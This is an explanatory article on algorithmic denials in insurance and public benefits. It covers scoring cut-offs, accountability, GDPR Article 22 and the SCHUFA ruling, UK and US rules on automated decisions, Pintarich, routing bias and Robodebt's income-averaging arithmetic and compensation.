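# Algorithmic denials in insurance and public benefits: override, appeal and accountability

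## How a model's score becomes a denial

Many insurers and public agencies use a model to help decide whether to pay for an operation, a roof repair or a carer, or whether to continue an unemployment benefit. A model is any procedure that turns data about a person into a score, a class or a recommendation, whether people wrote its rules by hand or a computer derived them from past cases. An algorithmic denial occurs when a model's output leads the insurer or agency to refuse, reduce or end care, cover or a benefit, or to demand money back. The institution is the insurer or agency in whose name the denial is issued. An outside company, the vendor, often builds or runs the model. The claimant is the person who asks for the care, cover or benefit, or already receives it.

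*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that American patients have brought class actions over particular algorithms. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an automated system in Michigan falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefit of fraud. Arguments about such cases tend to centre on who could have changed the outcome and who can hold the institution accountable for it. Both depend on the steps between the data and the decision letter.

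### One request, from form to appeal

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old woman who lives alone asks a public agency for level 3 home care, which pays for fourteen hours of help a week, compared with nine at level 2.

An assessor visits a woman at home and fills in a form. For washing and dressing, the form allows three answers: no help, help on some days, or help every day. The woman has had a good week and says she mostly manages, so the assessor picks "help on some days". Software that the agency rents from a vendor then gives points to each answer: 14 for mobility, 12 for washing and dressing, 10 for meals, 8 for continence, 11 for memory and 7 for living alone. The total is 62. Level 3 starts at 65, so the software proposes level 2.

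Next the file goes to a reviewer, the person inside the institution or its vendor who sees the model's output before the denial goes out. If the reviewer replaces the model's outcome, that is an override. This reviewer sees the total and the proposed level, finds nothing odd, and confirms the level. The agency posts a letter awarding level 2 and giving the claimant 28 days to appeal. Her daughter asks for the file, notices the answer on washing, and appeals. A tribunal hears that the woman needs help every day, an answer that carries 16 points. Her total becomes 66, and she gets her fourteen hours some months late.

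The software added correctly, so checking its addition would not have revealed the problem. The problem began at the kitchen table, when a conversation became one of three answers. Six answers then became a number, and the number became a level, with information lost at each step. The reviewer's screen no longer showed the fact that mattered. The appeal worked because somebody had kept the answers and somebody else thought to ask for them. The Australian government uses a similar type of scoring tool to sort older people into home-care funding classes.

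Institutions put models at other points on this path too. Martin and colleagues lay out the range for unemployment insurance. At one end is software that turns scanned forms into text. Further along come tools that summarise documents, check draft decisions for errors, flag claims as suspicious or propose an outcome for an official to review, and at the far end are systems that settle a claim with no human look at it. They argue that safeguards should grow with a tool's influence on the outcome, since an agency that had to treat a text scanner like an automatic adjudicator would drown in procedure. That seems right as a rule of thumb. But the home-care case shows where it can mislead: a scanner that misread "every day" as "some days" would have cost the woman the same five hours. (When the law treats a model's output as the decision itself is a separate matter.)

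### Hand-written rules and learned models

The points table in the example is a hand-written rule. A committee decided that daily help with washing is worth 16 points, and anyone with the table and the form can redo the sum.

A learned model's weights come from past cases. A developer collects the answers of, say, ten thousand earlier claimants and the hours of care they received, and a fitting procedure searches for the weights that best reproduce those hours. The output may look identical, a 62, but nobody chose the weight on washing, and in a complicated model nobody can readily say what it is. If earlier staff gave fewer hours to women with a husband at home, the model will tend to do so as well. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), which summarises an article by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello and three colleagues,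 gives the same warning about tools trained on insurers' past coverage decisions.

Regulators often treat the two kinds separately. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, excluded scorecards and tables of points when it surveyed health insurers about AI (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*). Under the survey's definition of AI, the invented agency could truthfully have said it used none.

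Accountability for denials has to cover both fixed rules and learned models, because the claimant gets the same letter and loses the same hours of care either way. Some of the worst failures involved no machine learning. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. KFF describes a US Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator accused of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without reviewing each patient's medical need. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended with a fund to compensate patients. The main difference is that anyone can read a bad rule, while finding a bad weight in a learned model usually takes tests on many cases.

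### What a denial takes away

The effect of a denial depends heavily on its timing. KFF distinguishes three points at which a health insurer reviews a request: before treatment (prior authorisation), during it (concurrent review) and afterwards (retrospective review). A refusal before treatment leaves the patient to wait, pay or go without. A refusal during treatment ends care that has already begun, such as a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. After treatment, the dispute is over the bill. A home or motor insurer can refuse to sell or renew a policy, reject a claim, or pay less than the repair costs.

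Denials of public benefits take the same forms, but agencies also demand repayment, often of money that claimants have already spent on rent and food. Martin and colleagues note that some people in Michigan who lost their benefits also reported fines of up to $100,000.

### The two mistakes at any cut-off

Wherever the institution sets the line, it can make two mistakes. A wrongful denial refuses someone who qualifies. A wrongful approval grants something to someone who does not. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for level 3 and that a careful panel with unlimited time would find that 400 of them qualify. With invented but plausible numbers, two cut-offs might compare like this:

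| Cut-off | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 25 | 110 |

Lowering the cut-off by five points spares 35 people a wrongful denial and adds 60 wrongful approvals. Whether that does less harm overall depends on *w*, the number of wrongful approvals that are as harmful as one wrongful denial. The lower cut-off does less harm when 35*w* is greater than 60, that is, when *w* exceeds about 1.7. Whoever chose 65 has in effect made a judgement about *w*, even if nobody wrote it down. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better score, which may only take a better question about washing.

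A wrongful denial harms the claimant, who may go without treatment, miss rent or have to work through an appeal, and it burdens relatives who fill the gap. The cost of a wrongful approval falls first on the institution, which spreads it thinly over taxpayers or premium payers. The institution that sets the cut-off therefore bears the cost of wrongful approvals directly, but is affected by wrongful denials mainly when somebody appeals. Cut-offs may therefore rise gradually when no outsider reviews them, though this does not prove that they do.

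In fraud models, by contrast, a high score counts against the claimant. An agency that lowers the cut-off catches more fraud but also wrongly accuses more people.

### Why institutions automate

The most obvious reason to use models is volume. US health insurers process millions of claims a year, and public agencies face sudden surges in demand. Martin and colleagues report that 97 percent of unemployment applications led to on-time payment before the COVID-19 pandemic, but fewer than 60 percent did when applications spiked.

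DeFrain and colleagues reproduce insurers' answers to regulators about their use of AI. One insurer uses it on incoming requests "to enhance process consistency and efficiency". Another is considering it to get requests into the system faster, several want to approve claims more efficiently, and others look for duplicate bills and signs of fraud. Cost is another reason to automate. Mello and colleagues describe prior authorisation as expensive, slow and a major source of burnout among doctors. They also point out that most requests are approved. Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers' version of the US public programme for older people, approved more than 93 percent of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023. Automating the easy approvals would leave reviewers more time for hard cases.

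Human officials' poor record makes the case for consistency look stronger. Nearly half of the denials in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, in 2022 either rested on a human official's error or went out without proper notice, according to Martin and colleagues. A points table gives the same answers the same score, but it also repeats its mistakes. A badly weighted question harms every claimant who gives the affected answer, whereas a careless official harms only the claimants whose cases they handle. There is little evidence on whether automation has made insurers' outcomes better or worse. Mello complains that insurers say their tools benefit customers but have not released the data that would show it.

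### How many insurers use these tools

In the newest survey, sixteen states questioned 93 large health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, and NAIC (2025) reported that 84 percent already used AI in some capacity. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives a figure of 92 percent when insurers that planned to use AI or were exploring it are included. On that wider measure, the figures are 88 percent of 193 motor insurers and 70 percent of 194 home insurers, according to NAIC's summary page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in April 2026.

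The three surveys are not strictly comparable, because the health survey counted generalised linear models, a long-established statistical technique, and the other two did not. The motor results date from 2022 and the home results from 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares health's 84 percent with the 88 and the 70 as if all three measured the same thing, but the closer match is 92. The health survey also left out self-funded employer plans, which, KFF notes, enrol most American workers with employer cover.

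A company can use AI heavily without using it to deny anything, so answers about particular tasks are more telling. Of the 76 insurers in the survey that sold individual medical policies, 52 used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorisation requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. For denial, the numbers were 9 and 4. One insurer explained that its model could either approve a request or send it to a person for ordinary review. This protects patients from a fully automatic refusal, but the model still influences denials. It selects the requests that people may go on to refuse, and a reviewer who knows that the model did not approve a request may not judge it independently.

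DeFrain and colleagues also report that 54 of 84 insurers said none of their models ran without human intervention, and another 21 said 5 percent did. These are shares of models, though, and a single automatic model can handle a great many claims.

Property insurers use the tools differently. Gaffney (2023) reports in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* that 54 percent of home insurers used AI in claims, mostly to sort incoming claims, recover payouts from whoever caused the loss, and read photographs of damage. Only two companies used it to set the settlement amount, and a couple were researching its use to approve or deny claims. Among motor insurers, 70 percent used AI in claims, according to NAIC, and 50 companies used it to help set what they paid. Home insurers' models have their effect earlier, when someone applies for a policy. Ninety-one companies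 had underwriting models, mainly to reject applications automatically, inform rejections by staff, or verify policy details.

Advisory uses of algorithms are common, and regulators have chosen to include them in a tool for examining insurers' AI. Minutes from NAIC (2026) show that a life insurers' trade body asked the regulators' working group to exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. The group kept them in, reasoning that they influence decisions.

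### Who can call the institution to account

When the woman in the example asks why she got nine hours, someone must have a duty to answer. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

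The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. An agency that publishes its points table is transparent, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability, but publication alone does not make the agency answer to anyone in particular. Consulting the public before the launch does not qualify either, because accountability means accounting for conduct after the fact. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, and prefers that word to "sanctions" to avoid excluding ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

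The actor can be the institution, a vendor or a reviewer, but not the model, which owes no duties and has nothing to lose. Several bodies can serve as the forum. A supervisor, such as a state insurance commissioner, can demand files on thousands of claims and penalise the insurer. A tribunal can replace the outcome in one case. Courts rule on whether a practice is lawful and may award compensation, an ombudsman investigates complaints and recommends a remedy, and a legislature can summon the responsible minister or rewrite the scheme. These differences in reach matter to claimants. The tribunal that restored the woman's hours had no reason to ask how many other people had lost four points on the same question. A supervisor might find that out but would usually have no power to raise her hours.

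*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public affected by the system to Bovens's pair as a third party, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. This is useful here because an agency and its supervisor can satisfy each other completely while claimants go unheard.

All these bodies depend on records. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to algorithms, treats any record-keeping as potential support for accountability if it helps an actor give an account to a forum. For the home-care request, the relevant records are the assessor's answers, the version of the points table, the cut-off in force that day, what the reviewer saw and whether the reviewer changed anything. An agency that stored only the total could not have shown the tribunal which answer produced it.

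## When the model's output counts as the decision

In the home-care example, the software proposed a level and a reviewer confirmed it. Many legal duties apply only to decisions, so it matters which of these steps counts as one. If the software's proposal counts, European data protection law may forbid it or require safeguards, but if only the reviewer's confirmation counts, the agency can answer that a person decided. Legislatures and courts have set different tests for this, so an arrangement that passes one can fail another.

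### Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Even when an exception applies, a solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, a restriction that affects much of health insurance and home care.

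A decision can sometimes count as "solely automated" even when a person is involved, according to a survey of the case law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2022). European data protection authorities anticipated that organizations might add a clerk at the end of the process to avoid the rule, so their 2018 guidance requires that person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud by solely automated means, because the company had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part.

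An institution might also try to avoid accountability by dividing the work between two organisations. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

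The CJEU rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 requires a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effects, the referring German court had found that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to refusal in almost all cases. Where a score plays "a determining role" in this way, calculating it is itself a decision, even though another company sends the refusal.

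The judges worried that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the woman, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA reached the number. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds institutions even when nobody invokes it.

The ruling fits some denials better than others. SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account and passed them to independent customers, much as a company does when it sells fraud scores to many insurers. A vendor that runs one insurer's model on that insurer's instructions is usually in a different position, because the insurer controls the data and is responsible for the processing. The ruling also leaves open how often a score must lead to refusal before its role is "determining". The German finding was that poor scores led to refusal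 in "almost all" cases, and a score that leads to refusal 60 percent of the time might or might not qualify.

### Brussels reconsiders Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would allow decisions based solely on automated processing, but only in the three cases that are now exceptions to a ban. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. The two versions are logically nearly the same, since both permit these decisions only in the three cases, but judges might read the exceptions more generously if the text no longer begins with a ban.

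The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. It would let an insurer rely on the exception even where staff could have made the decision, which would defeat the argument that automation in such cases is not "necessary" for a contract.

Member governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed position on the amendment. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that dropped it. A revised Council draft of May 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) brought back a version that was again worded as a right, but its explanatory text still let an institution automate a contractual decision that a human could take. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February,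 after which the two sides must negotiate. Until they finish, Article 22 applies in its original form.

A looser contract exception would matter mainly to private insurers, because benefits agencies normally rely on a statute. Insurers would still need to satisfy the separate rule on health data.

Another part of the package could make it harder for outsiders to check human involvement. It would let institutions refuse a request for personal data if they can show that the person made it with abusive intent. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights. Without these requests, a claimant may have little evidence of what the reviewer did.

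### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with new rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under these rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

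The Act thus states what European regulators and courts had to read into "solely". It also makes it less important whether a decision counts as solely automated, because a British institution may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided it tells the person, lets them make representations, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. A restriction like the old prohibition remains only for sensitive data, including health data. A motor insurer could therefore lawfully automate the rejection of a claim for a dented door, but an insurer that did the same using medical records would need the claimant's explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

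### American bans on AI as the sole basis

US state laws focus on who refuses treatment. KFF reports that Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary and forbids insurers to rely solely on an "algorithmic automated process" to do so. Alabama requires insurers that use AI in prior authorisation to base the outcome on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. California's statute, as written, goes further and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, in whole or in part. Under federal rules, a health professional must review any medical-necessity denial by a Medicare Advantage plan, and the plan may not use an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, the rule does not mention AI, but it requires "an individual" with suitable expertise to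 make the decision when a managed-care company refuses a service.

These laws cover less than they seem to. Almost all the state laws deal with medical necessity, but an insurer can refuse a claim for other reasons. KFF points out that the laws do not necessarily cover administrative denials, so if a plan excludes a treatment, software may be able to reject the claim with no clinician involved. Federal employee benefits law probably also overrides the state laws for employers' self-funded plans. In 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving general consumer protection in place. KFF treats it as an open question whether Congress can override the state protections for insurance claims.

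### Australia and the mental process

An Australian tax case depended on whether there had been a decision. In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office entered details about a taxpayer named Pintarich into a template, and a computer produced a letter. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in settlement of his debt, including interest. Pintarich paid, but the Office then pursued him for more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

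In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the Australian Taxation Office. They held that to make a decision, someone must reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it through an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as agencies automate more of their work.

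The High Court declined to hear an appeal. But Parliament can override the majority's test by statute, and it has done so in social security, where the law treats the output of an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's Secretary. The test therefore matters most where an agency automates decisions without such a provision.

### Four hard cases

Institutions rarely fully automate a denial. The table shows how the tests would probably apply to four common ways of dividing the work between people and software, assuming the denial counts as significant.

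| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | UK Act | US medical-necessity laws | *Pintarich* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves easy requests and sends the rest to clinicians | Clinician decides, unless routing nearly always ends in refusal | Clinician decides, if the review is genuine | Allowed in most states | Clinician's conclusion is a decision |
| A fraud flag triggers extra checks | Covered if the checks themselves hit the claimant hard | Covered if the checks themselves hit the claimant hard | Not covered | The flag is not a decision |
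| A reviewer signs a pre-filled recommendation | Solely automated if the signature is a formality | Solely automated if the signature is a formality | Probably allowed if a clinician signs | Probably a decision |
| A person only enters the data | Solely automated | Solely automated | Forbidden for medical-necessity denials | Probably no decision |

The laws differ most when a person only enters data. Under the GDPR and the UK Act, entering data does not count as involvement in a decision, so the lack of human judgement gives the claimant extra protection. Under the Australian case *Pintarich*, the same lack can leave the claimant without a decision to rely on or challenge. The taxpayer in that case could not hold the agency to its letter, and an agency could use the same reasoning against someone who wants a court to quash a refusal.

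Data entry can also be hard to recognise. The assessor in the home-care example only filled in a form, but choosing "help on some days" was a judgement, and it led to the woman losing her hours. This was probably not meaningful human involvement, because the British test concerns involvement in taking the decision, and the assessor neither set the level nor saw it. However, an agency that sends a trained nurse to spend two hours in someone's home could argue with some force that it was.

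British law treats a pre-filled recommendation differently from the laws of most of the American states. A British tribunal would have to consider how much of the outcome came from profiling, and a reviewer who signs everything would not help the institution's case. A law that bars AI as the *sole* basis for a decision is easier to satisfy, at least on a literal reading, because a clinician's signature supplies a second basis. California's wording, "in whole or in part", leaves less room for that argument. Under *Pintarich*, a reviewer who glances at the screen and agrees has probably gone through enough of a mental process to make a decision, even a poor one.

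A fraud flag does not itself deny a claim, but its consequences can bring it under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article covers acts that significantly affect a person, and the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". Suspending someone's only income for ten weeks while staff investigate a flag would very likely qualify, though asking a claimant for one more payslip hardly would. The suspension might still be lawful, because the preamble also allows states to authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud.

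Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, explain why such cases are hard to classify. They identify five complications in applying Article 22 to processes that combine manual and automated stages. Staff may review most people's cases properly while software alone decides those of a particular subset. It may be unclear which stage is the decision. A stage may harm only some of the people who pass through it, leaving it unclear whether "significant" refers to what could happen to anyone or to what did happen to this claimant. An early automated stage can rule out some outcomes before any person opens the file. And a lawyer who concentrates on the last stage may overlook earlier ones that largely determined the outcome.

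Two years later, the CJEU settled part of this in SCHUFA, ruling that an early step in the process can be a decision even if someone else takes a further one. The ruling does not help much when staff properly review only some of the files. Suppose an agency's staff study 95 percent of files with care but accept without checking whatever the model proposes for the other 5 percent, which happened to be filed late at night. Human involvement would look excellent on average. But Article 22 gives the right to each person, so a claimant in the 5 percent has a strong argument that their own decision was solely automated, though they would first have to find out that nobody had checked their file.

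### Whether AI "never denies care"

On an earnings call in July 2026, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

There is a serious argument behind these statements. If the software can only approve a request or pass it to a clinician, and clinicians used to review every request, then no patient is worse off. Some requests are approved faster, and the rest get the same review as before. In 2025 many insurers also pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorisation denials that involve clinical issues, so a named and licensed person would be responsible for each of these denials.

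An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument applies. Two hospitals each send an insurer 1,000 requests, all of which deserve approval. Clinicians wrongly refuse 5 percent of the deserving requests they review, so without software they wrongly refuse 50 from each hospital. The insurer then installs software that approves 800 requests from the first hospital and 600 from the second, perhaps because the second hospital's doctors write less detailed notes. Clinicians now review the remaining 200 requests from the first hospital and wrongly refuse 10, and review the remaining 400 from the second and wrongly refuse 20.

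Both groups are better off, as the insurers would predict. But patients at the second hospital now face twice the risk of a wrongful denial as patients at the first, for a reason unrelated to their health. Although a clinician issued all 30 wrongful denials, the software determined how many went to patients at each hospital.

In the TechTarget article, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners replies to the insurers that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in faulting insurers. But her point does not depend on her motives, and she says she is not accusing the reviewing physicians of bias.

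The insurers' argument also assumes that clinicians will keep refusing requests at the old rate, but knowing that the software did not approve a request may influence them. In the example, patients at the second hospital would be worse off than before if clinicians wrongly refused more than 12.5 percent of the deserving requests they saw (50 out of 400). For the first hospital, the threshold is 25 percent. Sutter wants insurers to publish separate approval, denial and overturn rates for requests that the software sent to people and those it did not. Those figures would do much to settle the question, but most insurers do not provide that level of detail.

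Routing of this kind would probably not be a decision under the SCHUFA ruling in ordinary prior authorisation. The approval rate that Mello and colleagues reported means that Medicare Advantage plans refused fewer than 7 requests in every 100. If software had approved 80 of the 100 straight away, clinicians would have refused at most 7 of the remaining 20, or about a third. That is far short of "almost all", even though a patient in the group of 20 faced five times the average risk of refusal. California's ban on software that *delays* care might reach further, if a court accepted that sending a request to a slower queue is a delay. That reading would be awkward, because the same statute requires clinicians to decide, and a request has to reach them somehow.

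### Routing as a harm of its own

A home insurance case suggests that a court can examine how an algorithm routes claims without calling the routing a decision. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in a federal court in Chicago in 2022, a Black homeowner from Illinois alleged that the insurer's fraud-screening algorithms sent Black customers' claims to extra scrutiny more often than white customers' claims. The alleged harm was the scrutiny itself, including longer waits, more paperwork and repeated calls. The complaint drew on a survey of roughly 800 State Farm policyholders, in which Black customers reported more of these burdens than white customers did.

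The suit relies on the Fair Housing Act, which bans racial discrimination in housing and related services. The plaintiffs argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice can be unlawful if it burdens one group more heavily without adequate justification, even unintentionally. In September 2023 the judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed a disparate-impact claim about the provision of services to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation, so the ruling is not evidence that State Farm's software did what the plaintiffs allege.

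The legal route is still useful because the plaintiffs have to prove that a specific practice caused a racial difference in how State Farm handled claims. They do not have to prove that an algorithm refused any claim, or that adjusters failed to use their own judgment. But proving the difference takes data about many customers, which State Farm has and the plaintiffs do not. The theory also protects only against discrimination on grounds that the Act names. It would not help a policyholder whom the software sends to extra scrutiny because of an unusual roof or a mistyped postcode, however long the wait.

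## Kinds of error in a denial, and which a reviewer can see

A reviewer can make a decision in every sense the law requires and still get it wrong. Whether the reviewer could have noticed depends largely on the kind of mistake, because only some kinds leave a trace in the claimant's file.

Denials go wrong in four main ways. The data about the person can be wrong, as in the home-care example, where the form recorded that the woman needed help with washing only on some days. The rule can be wrong because it misstates the law. If the regulations granted level 3 from 60 points, a cut-off of 65 would unlawfully deny it to everyone who scored 60 to 64. A learned model can make a wrong prediction, such as nine hours for a woman who needs fourteen, even if its estimates are good on average. Finally, a model can have the wrong target, such as predicting what a person's care cost last year when the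 institution needs to know how much care they need now.

A denial can be harsh without containing any of these errors. If parliament decides that public money will pay for at most nine hours a week, an agency that awards nine hours to a woman who needs fourteen has applied the law correctly. A reviewer or tribunal can usually do nothing for her, and her complaint belongs with the legislators.

### Wrong data: travel records and child benefit

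In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records showed a departure but no return, which suggested that they had emigrated. Many of the families had only been on holiday. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and over the land border, where nobody routinely checks passports. Others had booked flights and never boarded them. HMRC told parents to prove that they still lived in the UK. Thousands of them had been entitled to the money, and HMRC apologised.

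The rule was sound, since families who move abroad for good generally lose child benefit. The mistake was to treat a missing record of a family's return as proof that they had emigrated. A reviewer with payroll data could have caught many of these errors in individual files, because a parent whom a British employer pays every month has probably not emigrated. With the travel record alone, the reviewer would have seen a family that had apparently left and not come back. HMRC had compared travel and payroll records in a pilot, dropped the check when it expanded the exercise, and restored it after the complaints.

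### Wrong rule: how Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused most of its harm using income figures that were often correct. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared claimants' declared income with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve an overpayment, contacted the claimants and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and the government later added five more years. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7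 billion over five years, mostly from these reviews.

In the automated version, the department compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with what the claimant had declared. If the figures differed, it sent a letter telling the claimant to go online and explain. If the claimant did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the fortnightly average was more than the claimant could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the difference in benefit as a debt. It could add a 10 percent penalty, deduct repayments from current benefits, take tax refunds and use debt collectors.

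Claimants therefore had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people never saw a letter because it went to an old address. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

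### The arithmetic of averaging

Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a single woman without children works for 13 fortnights, earns A$13,000 and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on Newstart, then the unemployment benefit, with no other income. She is entitled to the full benefit and owes nothing.

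| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Cut based on the average | No benefit claimed | A$222.60 |

The cut comes from the 2016 income test in Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*. A Newstart claimant could earn A$104 a fortnight freely, then lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$500 therefore reduces the benefit by:

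(254 − 104) × 0.50 + (500 − 254) × 0.60 = 75.00 + 147.60 = A$222.60

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$2,893.80, or A$3,183.18 with the penalty. (The sum leaves out Working Credit, an allowance that let people keep more benefit when they took up work.)

Averaging can also make the cuts too small. If the same woman had stayed on Newstart all year, the correct cuts would have been A$522.60 in each fortnight of work, or A$6,793.80 in total. Cuts based on A$500 in all 26 fortnights would have totalled only A$5,787.60. The method was therefore poor at finding genuine overpayments and also produced false ones.

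It could give the right answer for someone with the same income every fortnight, but few claimants had a stable income. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and around 5 percent of those on Newstart had a stable income over the tax year. Of the others, more than 80 percent had periods when their income was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit while she studied, so her year looked much like the one in the table.

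### Unlawfulness and compensation

The government had legal warnings before the scheme started. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that said the plan would need a change in the law. According to the Royal Commission, the proposal then sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission.

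Parliament could perhaps have made averaging lawful, but only by changing the terms of payments people had received years earlier. The A$2,893.80 debt would then have been the correct result of a harsh policy, and ministers would have had to defend that policy in public.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period. In November the government settled Amato's case, accepted a Federal Court declaration to that effect, and stopped raising debts solely from averages. In 2020 it announced it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel another A$1.751 billion in debts.

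Compensation came separately, through a class action. In 2021 the court approved a first settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, which paid interest to some members of the group, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, about 450,000 people affected and a cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. Several people died by suicide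 after the department pursued them for debts, and the judge thanked two of their mothers for their part in the case.

Even after Robodebt, a debt can be lawful when nobody knows exactly when the income was earned. In June 2026 the High Court of Australia, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), ruled on the case of a student-age claimant who worked grocery store shifts. His payslips ran from Monday to Sunday, while his benefit fortnights began on a Thursday. For one payment of A$473.55, nobody could tell whether he had worked the hours before or after a new fortnight began. The court held that, under the law in force before December 2020, such income counted in the fortnight when he received it. That rule relies on a real payment with a known date, whereas Robodebt assigned income to fortnights in which a person might have had none.

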